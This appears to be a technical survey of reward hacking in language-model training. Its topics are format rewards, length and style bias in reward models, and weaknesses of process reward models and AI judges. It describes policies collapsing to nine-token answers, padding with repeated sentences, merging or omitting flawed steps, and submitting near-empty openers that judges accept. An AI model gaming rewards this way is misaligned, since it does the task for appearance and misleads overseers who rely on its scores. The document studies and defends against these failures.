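An average repetition score will barely change if only a few hard problems trigger this behaviour. Reflective words also became much more common under the length reward, especially on hard problems. Xin and colleagues mostly interpret this as deeper thinking, but their list includes words as common as "but", "since" and "step". They don't report how many responses were over-reflective, so it is unclear how much of the added length was padding.

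### The collapse to nine tokens

A model can also keep earning a format reward after it stops writing any of the reasoning that the format was supposed to organise. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. They wanted the model to explain its choice. The model gained 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It also gained 0.5 points each for including the reasoning tag and the label "Answer:", and lost 0.5 for each one it left out.

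For most of the run, the model wrote some reasoning before its prediction. As training approached step 24,000, responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Response length then fell to 9 tokens, just enough to pass the format check and state a prediction. It stayed there, and the reward recovered to about its earlier level.

The final model was right on 72.7% of test pairs, counting a pair only if it chose the correct idea in both orders. Before training, it scored 25.3% with reasoning, so its predictions had improved even though its explanations had disappeared. A correct prediction earned the full 4 points whether the explanation was careful or empty, so the model gained no reward for writing a longer one.

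To stop the model from leaving the format empty, Mule and colleagues penalized responses under 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model then padded its responses by repeating three or four sentences before its prediction.

Teaching the model to imitate a small set of written explanations before reinforcement learning worked better. With the same training algorithm, it kept producing coherent reasoning and reached 71.4%. With Dr. GRPO, it also reached 71.4%, but its explanations became shorter and often superficial. In some, the model claimed that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

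### What a rise in accuracy can establish

When accuracy rises under a format reward, the model has become better at producing right answers under the conditions of the test. This gain is useful to a developer who has no answer key, whether it comes from better formatting or a better method. It doesn't show that the reward measures the quality of reasoning, since every well-formatted response gets the same score.

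To credit a gain to the proxy, researchers need to know what would have happened without its particular signal. A random reward is a good control because it keeps the model, data and training procedure the same. Xin and colleagues didn't include one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest a simpler test, that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt that includes a few worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. Much of the apparent benefit could disappear under this test for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can gain almost 20 points from an irrelevant prompt.

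In the revised February 2026 abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The effects of "python" on Qwen and OLMo are opposite, which shows that testing a second model family guards against mistaking one model's habit for a property of the reward.

Even with these controls, we can't tell from accuracy whether a model still writes out its reasoning, as Mule and colleagues' model shows. Xin and colleagues' main results also cover only about 100 steps, too few to show a later decline like the one in Shao and colleagues' format run.

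## Length and style bias in reward models trained on preferences

A reward model trained on human preferences can favour long or heavily formatted answers even if nobody wrote a rule about length or format, because the answers people choose tend to be longer than the ones they reject. Developers often use such models where no program can check the answer. A policy trained against one may raise its score by padding its answers, as it can with an explicit length bonus.

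### How the preference gets in

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people, or another model, which one is better. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))
```

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The scores can therefore come to depend on any feature that helps predict those choices, even if it is unrelated to quality.

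Length helps a reward model predict which response people chose. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) showing that people chose the longer response 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Suppose the share is 60%. A reward model that could use only which response was longer would do best by scoring the longer one ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher in every pair, including the pairs where people chose the shorter one. A model that also uses the content needs length less, but it can still rely on length when it can't identify the right answer.

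*A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal and colleagues, showed that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. It also found that reinforcement learning with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains from a learned reward model. Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the effect of length by training a second, deliberately biased model to absorb it. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied the same problem with lists, bold text and emojis, and found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data could give a reward model a marked preference for a format.

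*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on a single sentence. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the statement false, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66, above that of the true one.

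### Style against correctness in mathematics

RM-Bench tests for this bias. GPT-4o wrote several solutions to each of the benchmark's 529 mathematics problems, and an automatic check against the known answer identified a right one and a wrong one. GPT-4o then rewrote both so that each exists in three versions: concise (about 320 tokens), detailed in plain text (about 500), and detailed with Markdown formatting (about 720). In an easy pair the right solution has the more elaborate style, in a matched pair both have the same style, and in a hard pair the wrong solution has the more elaborate style.

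In 2024, the top-ranked of nearly 40 reward models chose the right solution in only 28.4% of the hard mathematics pairs, far below the 50% it would have got by tossing a coin. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in a reward model they built from Gemma 2 9B and a public set of preference pairs. They then tried to repair it by changing how much each training pair counted. For each of 74,508 pairs, they estimated how extra weight would change the model's errors on easy and hard pairs, gave more weight to those that would help on hard ones, and trained the model again. About 5% of the pairs came out with a negative weight, so they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those. The table gives accuracy before and after the repair, averaged over five runs:

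| Domain | Easy | Matched | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |

The repair largely removed the style bias in chat, left much of it in mathematics and had no effect on code. Accuracy on pairs matched for style hardly changed in any of the three, so the repair changed how much style counted without making the model better at recognising a correct solution. On code, the model's accuracy was close to chance even on these pairs. The results may also overstate how well the method works, since Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench itself to calculate the weights.

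This weakness matters under GRPO, which can magnify small score differences within a group of solutions. If all the solutions are wrong, or the reward model can't distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones, style may account for most of those differences.

### Biases in five recent reward models

The bias doesn't always favour length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four strong recent reward models and an older one from 2023, based on the DeBERTa language model. For each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a long version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The last column shows the effect of a correction described below:

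| Reward model | Correct answer at normal length | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa scored near chance when the answers were similar in length and did well only when the correct answer was longer. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was longer, and the score of AllenAI's model fell by 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias toward long answers, which seems to have produced a bias against them.

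The long answers were nearly three times the normal length. The four newer models behave differently when lengths vary naturally. With 64 sampled responses to each grade-school problem, their within-problem correlation between length and score was between −0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa. A check on ordinary responses would therefore find almost no length bias in the newer models. But a policy can move well outside the ordinary range during training, as the extremal form of Goodhart's law describes.

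Fein and colleagues found several other biases:

- All five models penalised doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. A reward like this could discourage a model from admitting that a step is uncertain.
- In multiple-choice questions, accuracy depended on whether the correct option was A, B, C or D.
- The models often sided with a user who suggested a wrong answer, in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they got right without the suggestion.
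- Scores rose or fell slightly with how typical a text was of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but one reached 0.37.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports that the FsfairX reward model's accuracy on a general benchmark varied with formatting. The model picked the better response 91% of the time when that response had more exclamation marks than the other, and 71% when it had fewer. For paragraph breaks, the figures were 93% and 76%. The two groups in each comparison contain different prompts, so a bias toward these features may not explain the whole gap. For bold text, there seem to be only a handful of pairs in which the better response had less of it, too few to support a conclusion.

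### Removing the length direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues' correction works on a finished reward model and needs no retraining. Before it produces a score, the model represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues average h over long correct answers and over concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that separates long answers from concise ones. The correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

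```
h' = h - α(p·h)p
```

For the length correction, α is 1. The final score is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in h, r = w·h, so the correction changes the score to:

```
r' = r - (p·h)(w·p)
```

The term w·p is positive if the model rewards verbosity and negative if it penalises it. If w·p is −0.5, and p·h is 4 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, the correction adds 2 points to the long answer and 0.5 to the short one. If w·p were +0.5, it would subtract the same amounts, so one formula handles both kinds of bias.

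For AllenAI's model, the correction narrowed the gap between normal and long answers from 25 points to about 6. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method greatly reduced the penalty for expressing doubt, but it failed on agreement with users, where reducing harmful agreement usually reduced helpful agreement too. The direction p also captures anything else that changed when Llama rewrote the answers, such as clumsy explanations.

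Reducing the bias did little to help the reward models select correct answers. Fein and colleagues had each model pick the best of 64 responses to each of 807 grade-school problems. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less, as expected, since length had little effect on their scores for ordinary responses.

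A correction can also make matters worse if it is fitted to all prompts together. An earlier method from Huang and colleagues (2025) estimates how reward varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. On chat prompts, it cut the average overall correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But on grade-school problems, it raised the correlation within each problem from almost zero to between 0.07 and 0.15 for the four newer models, and the accuracy of AllenAI's selections fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. This is probably because harder problems get longer responses and lower scores, so subtracting the trend across problems adds a reward for length within each one.

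Shinoda and colleagues tested the same method on RM-Bench. It raised FsfairX's accuracy on hard pairs from 50% to 80% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88% to 60%, so the model now favoured the plainer style. Their own method fixes the neurons most strongly correlated with length, paragraph breaks and similar features at their median values. It avoided this reversal, but mostly because it changed very little, with FsfairX's accuracy on hard pairs going from 49.8% to 49.0%.

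### Training on pairs that separate length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, address the bias with new training data. They first test whether length decides a reward model's choice. When the model prefers a long response A to a short response B, they use GPT-4o-mini to rewrite A with the same meaning at about B's length, for example by cutting filler and repetition, and also to lengthen B to match A. If the reward model prefers B once the lengths match, they count a preference flip. They make several rewrites of each response and call the original choice length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flip. By this test, 47% of about 50,000 choices by a reward model with 3 billion parameters were length-biased.

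For each biased choice, they add two kinds of training pair:

| Pair | Length | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened A and B | About the same | Different | B is better |
| A and a version with details removed or altered | About the same | Different | A is better |

The first kind teaches the model that A's advantage came from its length, and the second teaches it to detect a loss of content when length gives no clue. The first label is the weak point because Kim and colleagues selected pairs in which the dataset's own label favoured the longer response, and the new label overrides it on the evidence of a small reward model.

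They fine-tuned a reward model on about 412,000 such pairs and tested it on human choices where people had preferred a much shorter response. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so the model was no longer biased towards length, but it did no better than chance. It also scored close to chance on the four categories of RewardBench, between 49% and 53%. Its accuracy in the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 fell from 35.0% to 24.4%, about the 25% expected from choosing at random among four answers.

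Even so, the new reward model produced a better chat model. An AI judge compared the trained policies with Llama 2 7B Chat, with the results adjusted for length. The policy trained with the original reward model won 19.0% of comparisons, and the one trained with the new reward model won 37.2%, with responses about 45% shorter. Removing the length preference can't be the whole explanation, because another method, ODIN, removed almost as much of it but its policy won only 12.2%. Kim and colleagues didn't test the trained policies on reasoning.

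### Fitting the shape of the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly. A simple length penalty does not fit this pattern, because it is accurate only if each extra token adds the same amount of unearned reward.

Suppose length bias adds 1 point to the score of a 50-token response and 2 points to the scores of 100-token and 300-token responses. A penalty of 0.01 points per token subtracts 0.5, 1 and 3 points, which leaves errors of +0.5, +1 and −1. The penalty puts the 300-token response 2 points behind the 100-token one, although the bias had raised both scores equally.

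To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire the bias. They then train a small network f that sees only the length of a response and learns to track the reward model's score as closely as it can. Finally, the two models take turns, switching every eight steps:

```
Update f:                 maximise |corr(r, f(length))|
Update the reward model:  minimise |corr(r, f(length))| + preference loss
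```

corr is the correlation over a batch of responses, and the preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry training error. The first line finds any pattern in the scores that length can still predict. The second line removes that pattern while keeping the scores consistent with people's choices.

For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on comparisons where people had chosen the longer response and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on those where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed (70.1% to 69.8%). When the reward model picked the best of eight chat responses, the length-adjusted win rate over a common reference model rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, and the average response shrank from 148 to 125 tokens.

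Zhao and colleagues tested the method on chat and instruction following. Their fitted curves cover responses of up to about 300 tokens, whereas responses from the reasoning models in Chen, Min and colleagues' comparison averaged several thousand. Like Huang and colleagues' method, it also computes the correlation across prompts, so on mathematics it could fail to separate length from difficulty.

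### When length is a virtue

All these repairs face the objection that a longer answer is sometimes better because it is longer. A proof needs its intermediate steps, and a user may ask for a detailed explanation. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often prefer more detail and that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero. If so, forcing the correlation to zero discards information about quality.

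Wang and colleagues' repair lowered accuracy on the easy pairs in one part of RM-Bench from 96.3% to 52.2%. This part consists of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a short refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a brief refusal.

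One response is to treat length differently depending on the query. Bu and colleagues (2025) add a component that adjusts the reward based on the prompt, so that length could count for more in a request for a full derivation than in a request for a single number. Wang and colleagues tried a coarser version, with separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. It gained 10.2 points on hard pairs instead of 14.2, but lost only 5.6 on easy ones instead of 14.0. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

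Fein and colleagues instead aim for neutrality only between equally correct answers. This suits mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to an essay.

A length penalty that shortens responses as intended can still harm accuracy and calibration. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and a strong preference-trained reward model, subtracting up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and that confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Reward models already tend to penalise expressions of doubt, and a length penalty discourages them further because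 they take up tokens. The training prompts were general instructions, so the loss could be quite different on long mathematical derivations.

A benchmark of fixed responses would miss this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on such responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. In their proof, the same corrected reward helps or harms depending on the policy training starts from. They recommend training a policy against the corrected reward, or at least using it to select among sampled responses, and then measuring correctness along with length, confidence and agreement with users. They surveyed 30 published correction methods, and none had been reported with all the evidence this requires.

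## How process reward models and AI judges score padded or empty reasoning

A process reward model can give a correct step a higher score just because it is wordier. AI judges are less consistent. GPT-5-mini was especially likely to reject long steps that human experts had accepted, while several other judges accepted answers with no reasoning. What a policy learns from such scores also depends on how the training code combines them, since adding up step scores, unlike taking the lowest one, rewards extra steps.

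### The same steps in more words

Many process reward models score a step between 0 and 1 by comparing two tokens, one that stands for "correct" and one for "incorrect". If l₊ and l₋ are the model's raw scores for the two tokens, the step gets:

```
r = exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋))
```

Length doesn't appear in the formula, but the wording of a step can still affect l₊ and l₋. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect by lengthening the steps of existing mathematics solutions, either by writing each step twice or by having a DeepSeek model rewrite it in more words. In the pencil problem, "12 × 8 = 96" might become "12 × 8 = 96. 12 × 8 = 96." or "To find the total number of pencils, we multiply the 12 boxes by the 8 pencils in each box, which gives 96."

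Zheng and colleagues prompted DeepSeek to rewrite reasoning steps while keeping the number of steps the same and leaving any mistakes in place. They checked 300 rewritten pairs by hand and found that 95.3% had kept their meaning. The longer steps consistently got higher scores. The researchers plot the two sets of scores but don't give an average increase, so the direction of the bias is clearer than its size.

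Another experiment tested how the bias affects the choice between solutions. For each question, the model had to pick the best solution from eight originals and eight lengthened ones. Each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step.

### Subtracting the effect of length

CoLD, short for Counterfactually-Guided Length Debiasing, corrects each step's score with an estimate of how much of it comes from length:

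```
r* = r·s - c·s - αℓ
   = s(r - c) - αℓ
```

Here r is the original score, ℓ is the step's length in tokens, and s is a number between 0 and 1 produced by a second, smaller model called the bias estimator. The constants c and α set the strength of the correction, and values of about 1.1 for c and 0.0001 for α worked well. With c at about 1.1, r − c is negative because r is always below 1, so a larger s lowers the final score.

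Suppose a 50-token step has r = 0.80 and s = 0.5, and a 100-token version of it has r = 0.85 and s = 0.7. The longer version has the higher original score. After the correction, the short step scores 0.5 × (−0.30) − 0.005 = −0.155 and the long one scores 0.7 × (−0.25) − 0.010 = −0.185, so the short step ranks higher.

The full method trains the two models together so that the bias estimator's output correlates with step length as strongly as possible and the process reward model's score correlates with step length as little as possible. The product r·s must also predict whether steps are correct, which stops the reward model from losing information about correctness along with length. The approach resembles the fitted length curve for preference-trained reward models, but applies to single steps.

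If the bias estimator learned to recognise good mathematics, the correction would subtract some of the credit for it. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by shifting the ID number of each input token by a small random amount. The shift turns many words into unrelated ones but leaves the length unchanged. Without this noise, accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 49.2% to 47.2%.

The table gives results for solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The grade-school problems come from GSM-Plus, a set of variations on GSM8K, and the last column averages the length of the selected solutions over both sets:

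| Scoring method | Competition problems | Grade-school problems | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original process reward model | 44.8% | 71.0% | 440 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 71.5% | 398 |
| Bias estimator only | 44.8% | 71.5% | 414 |
| Both, without joint training | 48.0% | 72.1% | 315 |
| Both, with joint training | 49.2% | 73.8% | 258 |

The drop in length partly reflects the design of the test. Half of the candidates are longer copies of the other half, and choosing an original over its copy reduces length without changing the answer. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, because accuracy improves only when the scorer picks a solution with a different answer. Averaged over both problem sets, the gain was 3.6 points for Llama's solutions and 1.1 points for those of two weaker models. On the competition problems, accuracy for solutions by Qwen3-Next-80B, a much stronger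 model, rose from 85.2% to 90.4%.

Corrections designed for preference-trained reward models often did worse. Two versions of Huang and colleagues' trend subtraction lowered accuracy on the competition problems from 44.8% to 40.4% and 39.0%. Too strong a length penalty also did harm: raising its weight, α, from 0.0001 to 0.1 produced the shortest selections but lowered average accuracy by 8 to 14 points, depending on which model had written the solutions. Some steps are evidently long because they contain necessary work.

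The correction doesn't seem to make the scorer worse at finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can locate the first wrong step, the debiased model averaged 60.9, versus 56.5 for another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same collection of human labels. Zheng and colleagues also used a debiased process reward model to train a small Qwen model with GRPO. The trained model was more accurate and wrote shorter responses than one trained with the uncorrected scores.

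### A judge that rejects long steps

The opposite pattern appears in Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*. They had GPT-5-mini judge 594,690 steps from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people have labelled the steps of mathematics solutions, and compared its verdicts with the human labels:

| Step length in characters | Number of steps | Accepted by experts | Accepted by GPT-5-mini | Difference in points |
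|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 93,250 | 90.4% | 80.3% | −10.1 |
| 50 to 100 | 253,448 | 91.7% | 85.0% | −6.7 |
| 100 to 200 | 229,984 | 91.3% | 83.7% | −7.6 |
| 200 to 500 | 17,820 | 92.1% | 62.2% | −29.9 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 158 | 84.2% | 54.4% | −29.7 |
| Over 1,000 | 30 | 80.0% | 50.0% | −30.0 |

GPT-5-mini was stricter than the experts at every step length, and the gap in acceptance rates grew to about 30 percentage points for steps of more than 200 characters. Unlike Zheng and colleagues' experiment, this comparison doesn't hold the content fixed. Long steps tend to come late in a solution, and GPT-5-mini also became stricter as solutions went on. Its acceptance rate was slightly higher than the experts' in the first fifth of a solution, but 32.2 percentage points lower in the last fifth.

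A step's position in its solution could explain the whole length effect. Only about 18,000 steps have more than 200 characters, while about 48,000 fall in the last fifth of their solutions. If most of the long steps were among those 48,000, they would show a gap of roughly 30 points even if length had no effect on GPT-5-mini's judgments. Zheng and colleagues lengthened whole solutions; lengthening early and late steps separately would show whether length has an effect apart from position.

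The judge's treatment of restatement (steps that only rephrase earlier material) also depended on position. GPT-5-mini accepted such steps 9.7 points more often than the experts did near the start of a solution and 43.9 points less often near the end. A policy trained on these verdicts could restate the question at the beginning without penalty but would risk a penalty for summing up at the end.

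Murugaboopathy and colleagues correct the judge by adding a short summary of its errors to the prompt. They find these errors by comparing its verdicts with expert labels on a sample of steps. For example, they might write that the judge accepts 83.1% of steps when the true rate is 91.3%, and that it is strictest on computation and verification steps. The judge then grades new steps using this prompt. If the correction doesn't bring its acceptance rate closer to the experts' on a fresh sample, they discard the new verdicts.

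On 1,000 test steps, the summary reduced the difference between the two acceptance rates from 7.8 points to 0.9. GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 76 sound steps instead of 144, and its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. But only 84 of the 1,000 steps were unsound, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 91.6%. GPT-5-mini caught 18 of the 84 before and 17 after. On a balanced sample of sound and unsound steps, its accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%.

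The summary therefore made the judge more lenient but no better at recognising mistakes. GLM-5.2, another 2026 model, had an acceptance rate within 1.4 points of the experts' from the start, but it was also weak at detecting unsound steps, scoring almost the same as GPT-5-mini. A judge whose acceptance rate is unbiased may therefore still not provide a useful training signal.

### Wrong steps that look right

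Many process reward models have the opposite fault to GPT-5-mini and accept too much. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compared how often several scorers accept correct and incorrect steps on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement:

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
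| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency to the training data. They find that 73.1% of steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because one bad step makes a solution incorrect. A model trained to label individual steps can do well on such data by accepting any step it is unsure about. GenPRM-7B is not lenient, since it rejects almost half of even the correct steps.

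They also derive what wrong acceptances do when a scorer picks one solution from a very large number of samples. Let p be the share of correct solutions, α the chance that the scorer accepts an incorrect one, and β the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the scorer only accepts or rejects, the final choice is in effect a random draw from the accepted solutions, and the chance that it is correct approaches:

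```
p(1 - β) / (p(1 - β) + (1 - p)α)
```

If α is 0, this equals 1 for any β below 1, so wrongly rejecting good solutions only increases the number of samples needed. If α is above 0, more sampling can't raise accuracy past a ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that wrong acceptances matter far more than wrong rejections. Their conclusion holds when a scorer makes only one kind of error. When it makes both, the formula shows that wrong rejections also lower the ceiling.

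Their repair, called PRISM, trains on pairs of possible next steps instead of single steps. Both steps in a pair follow the same partial solution, one is correct and the other isn't, and the loss is:

```
loss = -log σ(r(correct step) - r(wrong step))
```

where σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is large when the wrong step scores as high as the correct one, however high both scores are. Giving every step a high score therefore no longer helps.

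They got about 26,000 pairs from existing labels, then made more by using a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step. In the pencil problem, "96 − 20 = 76" is true, but it is a poor next step for a solution that hasn't yet worked out the 96. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without any new human labels. They trained the scorer on easy pairs first, then on harder ones. They left out pairs where the scorer had preferred the wrong step because they considered these too difficult to learn from reliably, but those pairs were also the clearest cases of the fault they set out to repair.

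The repaired version of Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct ones, up from 4.3%. If 30% of sampled solutions are correct and the same error rates apply to whole solutions, the ceiling, meaning the share of accepted solutions that are correct, rises from 37% to 44%. Ignoring the rejected correct solutions would give a rise from 38% to 48%.

A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K with the repaired model as the reward, compared with 31.2% with the original scorer. Its accuracy was also slightly higher on 500 competition problems (15.8% against 14.2%), but slightly lower on two other sets.

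PRISM's experiments don't vary length or format, so they can't show whether the repaired scorer resists padding. Using later steps as wrong examples trains the scorer to reject steps that come too soon. Padding more often repeats earlier steps, so using those as wrong examples would address it more directly.

### Adding, averaging or taking the lowest score

Even a scorer that judges every step correctly can reward padding if the training code adds up its scores. Take a solution with two good steps and one bad one, scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and add three trivial steps such as "We are asked about pencils", each scored 0.95:

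| Way of combining scores | Three steps | With three trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.00 | 4.85 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Padding can more than double the sum of a solution's step scores without removing a bad step, because every extra step with a positive score adds to the total. If the training rule subtracts something at each step, it can instead favor fewer steps. In an experiment of this kind in *Stop Summation*, by Cheng and colleagues, a model ended up writing everything as one step. The paper proposes basing credit on the minimum step score instead of the sum.

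Averaging the step scores limits how much padding can raise the total score, since the mean can't exceed the score of the best step. But enough filler will still hide an error. In this example, adding 14 trivial steps raises the mean to 0.9, the same as removing the bad step would. If a wrong step scores 0 and every other step scores 1, the mean is 0.8 with five steps and 0.95 with twenty.

The results from *LUCID* suggest that a solution's average step score can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right, even when the step scores are accurate. Murugaboopathy and colleagues ranked the available solutions to each of 7,348 problems by average step score. The top solution had the right answer for only 27.5% of the problems when the scores came from the experts' labels, and for 15.2% when they came from GPT-5-mini's verdicts. The team points out that averages of yes-or-no labels produce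 many ties and that a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer.

A statistical model trained on 1,000 expert labels did slightly better, at 28.9%, than the full set of expert labels. It predicted whether each step was sound without using the step's text, from GPT-5-mini's verdict and the step's type, position and length. These mostly surface features helped here, partly because the resulting probabilities broke ties. But the solutions were already written, and a policy in training could learn to change the length and position of its steps to get higher scores from the predictor.

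Padding in separate steps can't raise a minimum, but a policy can still raise it without reasoning better:

- **Padding the worst step.** Zheng and colleagues scored each solution by its minimum, and the uncorrected model still tended to select longer solutions than the debiased one. If extra words raise the score of every step, they also raise the lowest one.
- **Leaving out the worst step.** Without the 0.2 step, the example scores 0.9. The solution now has a gap where the mistake was, and a scorer that looks at one step at a time may not notice.
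- **Merging steps.** A doubtful claim may attract less attention inside a long step with several correct calculations than it would alone.
- **Writing fewer steps.** Every step is another chance for the scorer to reject something that is correct.

The last effect can be large with a strict judge. GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 144 of 916 sound steps, or 15.7%. If these errors were independent, a flawless five-step solution would have no steps rejected 43% of the time, and a flawless ten-step solution 18%. After Murugaboopathy and colleagues' correction, the figures would be 65% and 42%. Training a policy on the minimum of such verdicts would strongly reward putting the whole derivation into a few steps.

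Using the minimum step score also gives no credit for improving any step except the worst. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 earn the same reward as 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so a policy that fixes two of three weak steps gets no extra reward until it fixes the third. Multiplying the scores avoids this, but every step that scores below 1 lowers the product, so it penalises useful steps as well as trivial ones.

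### Judges that accept near-empty answers

Some judges compare a response with a reference answer and reply only yes or no. They are useful when a correct answer can take many forms. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that even with a reference answer, such judges often accept responses with almost no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that merely announces a solution.

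Researchers discovered that an AI judge could reward empty responses after a training run collapsed. The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, supplied the reward. The policy's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had stopped solving problems and was writing only opening phrases, which the judge kept marking as correct.

Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability q, and the judge grades real attempts accurately but accepts a near-empty response with probability f. The policy would drift this way when f is greater than q, because skipping the reasoning then has a higher expected reward. Zhao and colleagues tested ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions, and this judge accepted them 66.8% of the time on average. A policy that solved fewer than two-thirds of its problems could therefore have gotten more reward by submitting near-empty responses.

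Other general-purpose judges had average acceptance rates for empty responses between 6% and 81%. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest rate, while Claude 4 averaged 12% and GPT-4o 15%. Larger models weren't reliably better at rejecting these responses. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced rejecting empty responses with agreeing with GPT-4o's verdicts, and the error rate rose again in the largest models. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote helped in some cases but made the 7-billion-parameter model much worse.

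Showing the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question, worked better, especially in mathematics. On grade-school problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on broader reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer.

Zhao and colleagues' main fix was to train a judge on examples of the failure. They generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary judgements and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined set. The examples didn't include any of the ten test responses. The new judge accepted near-empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

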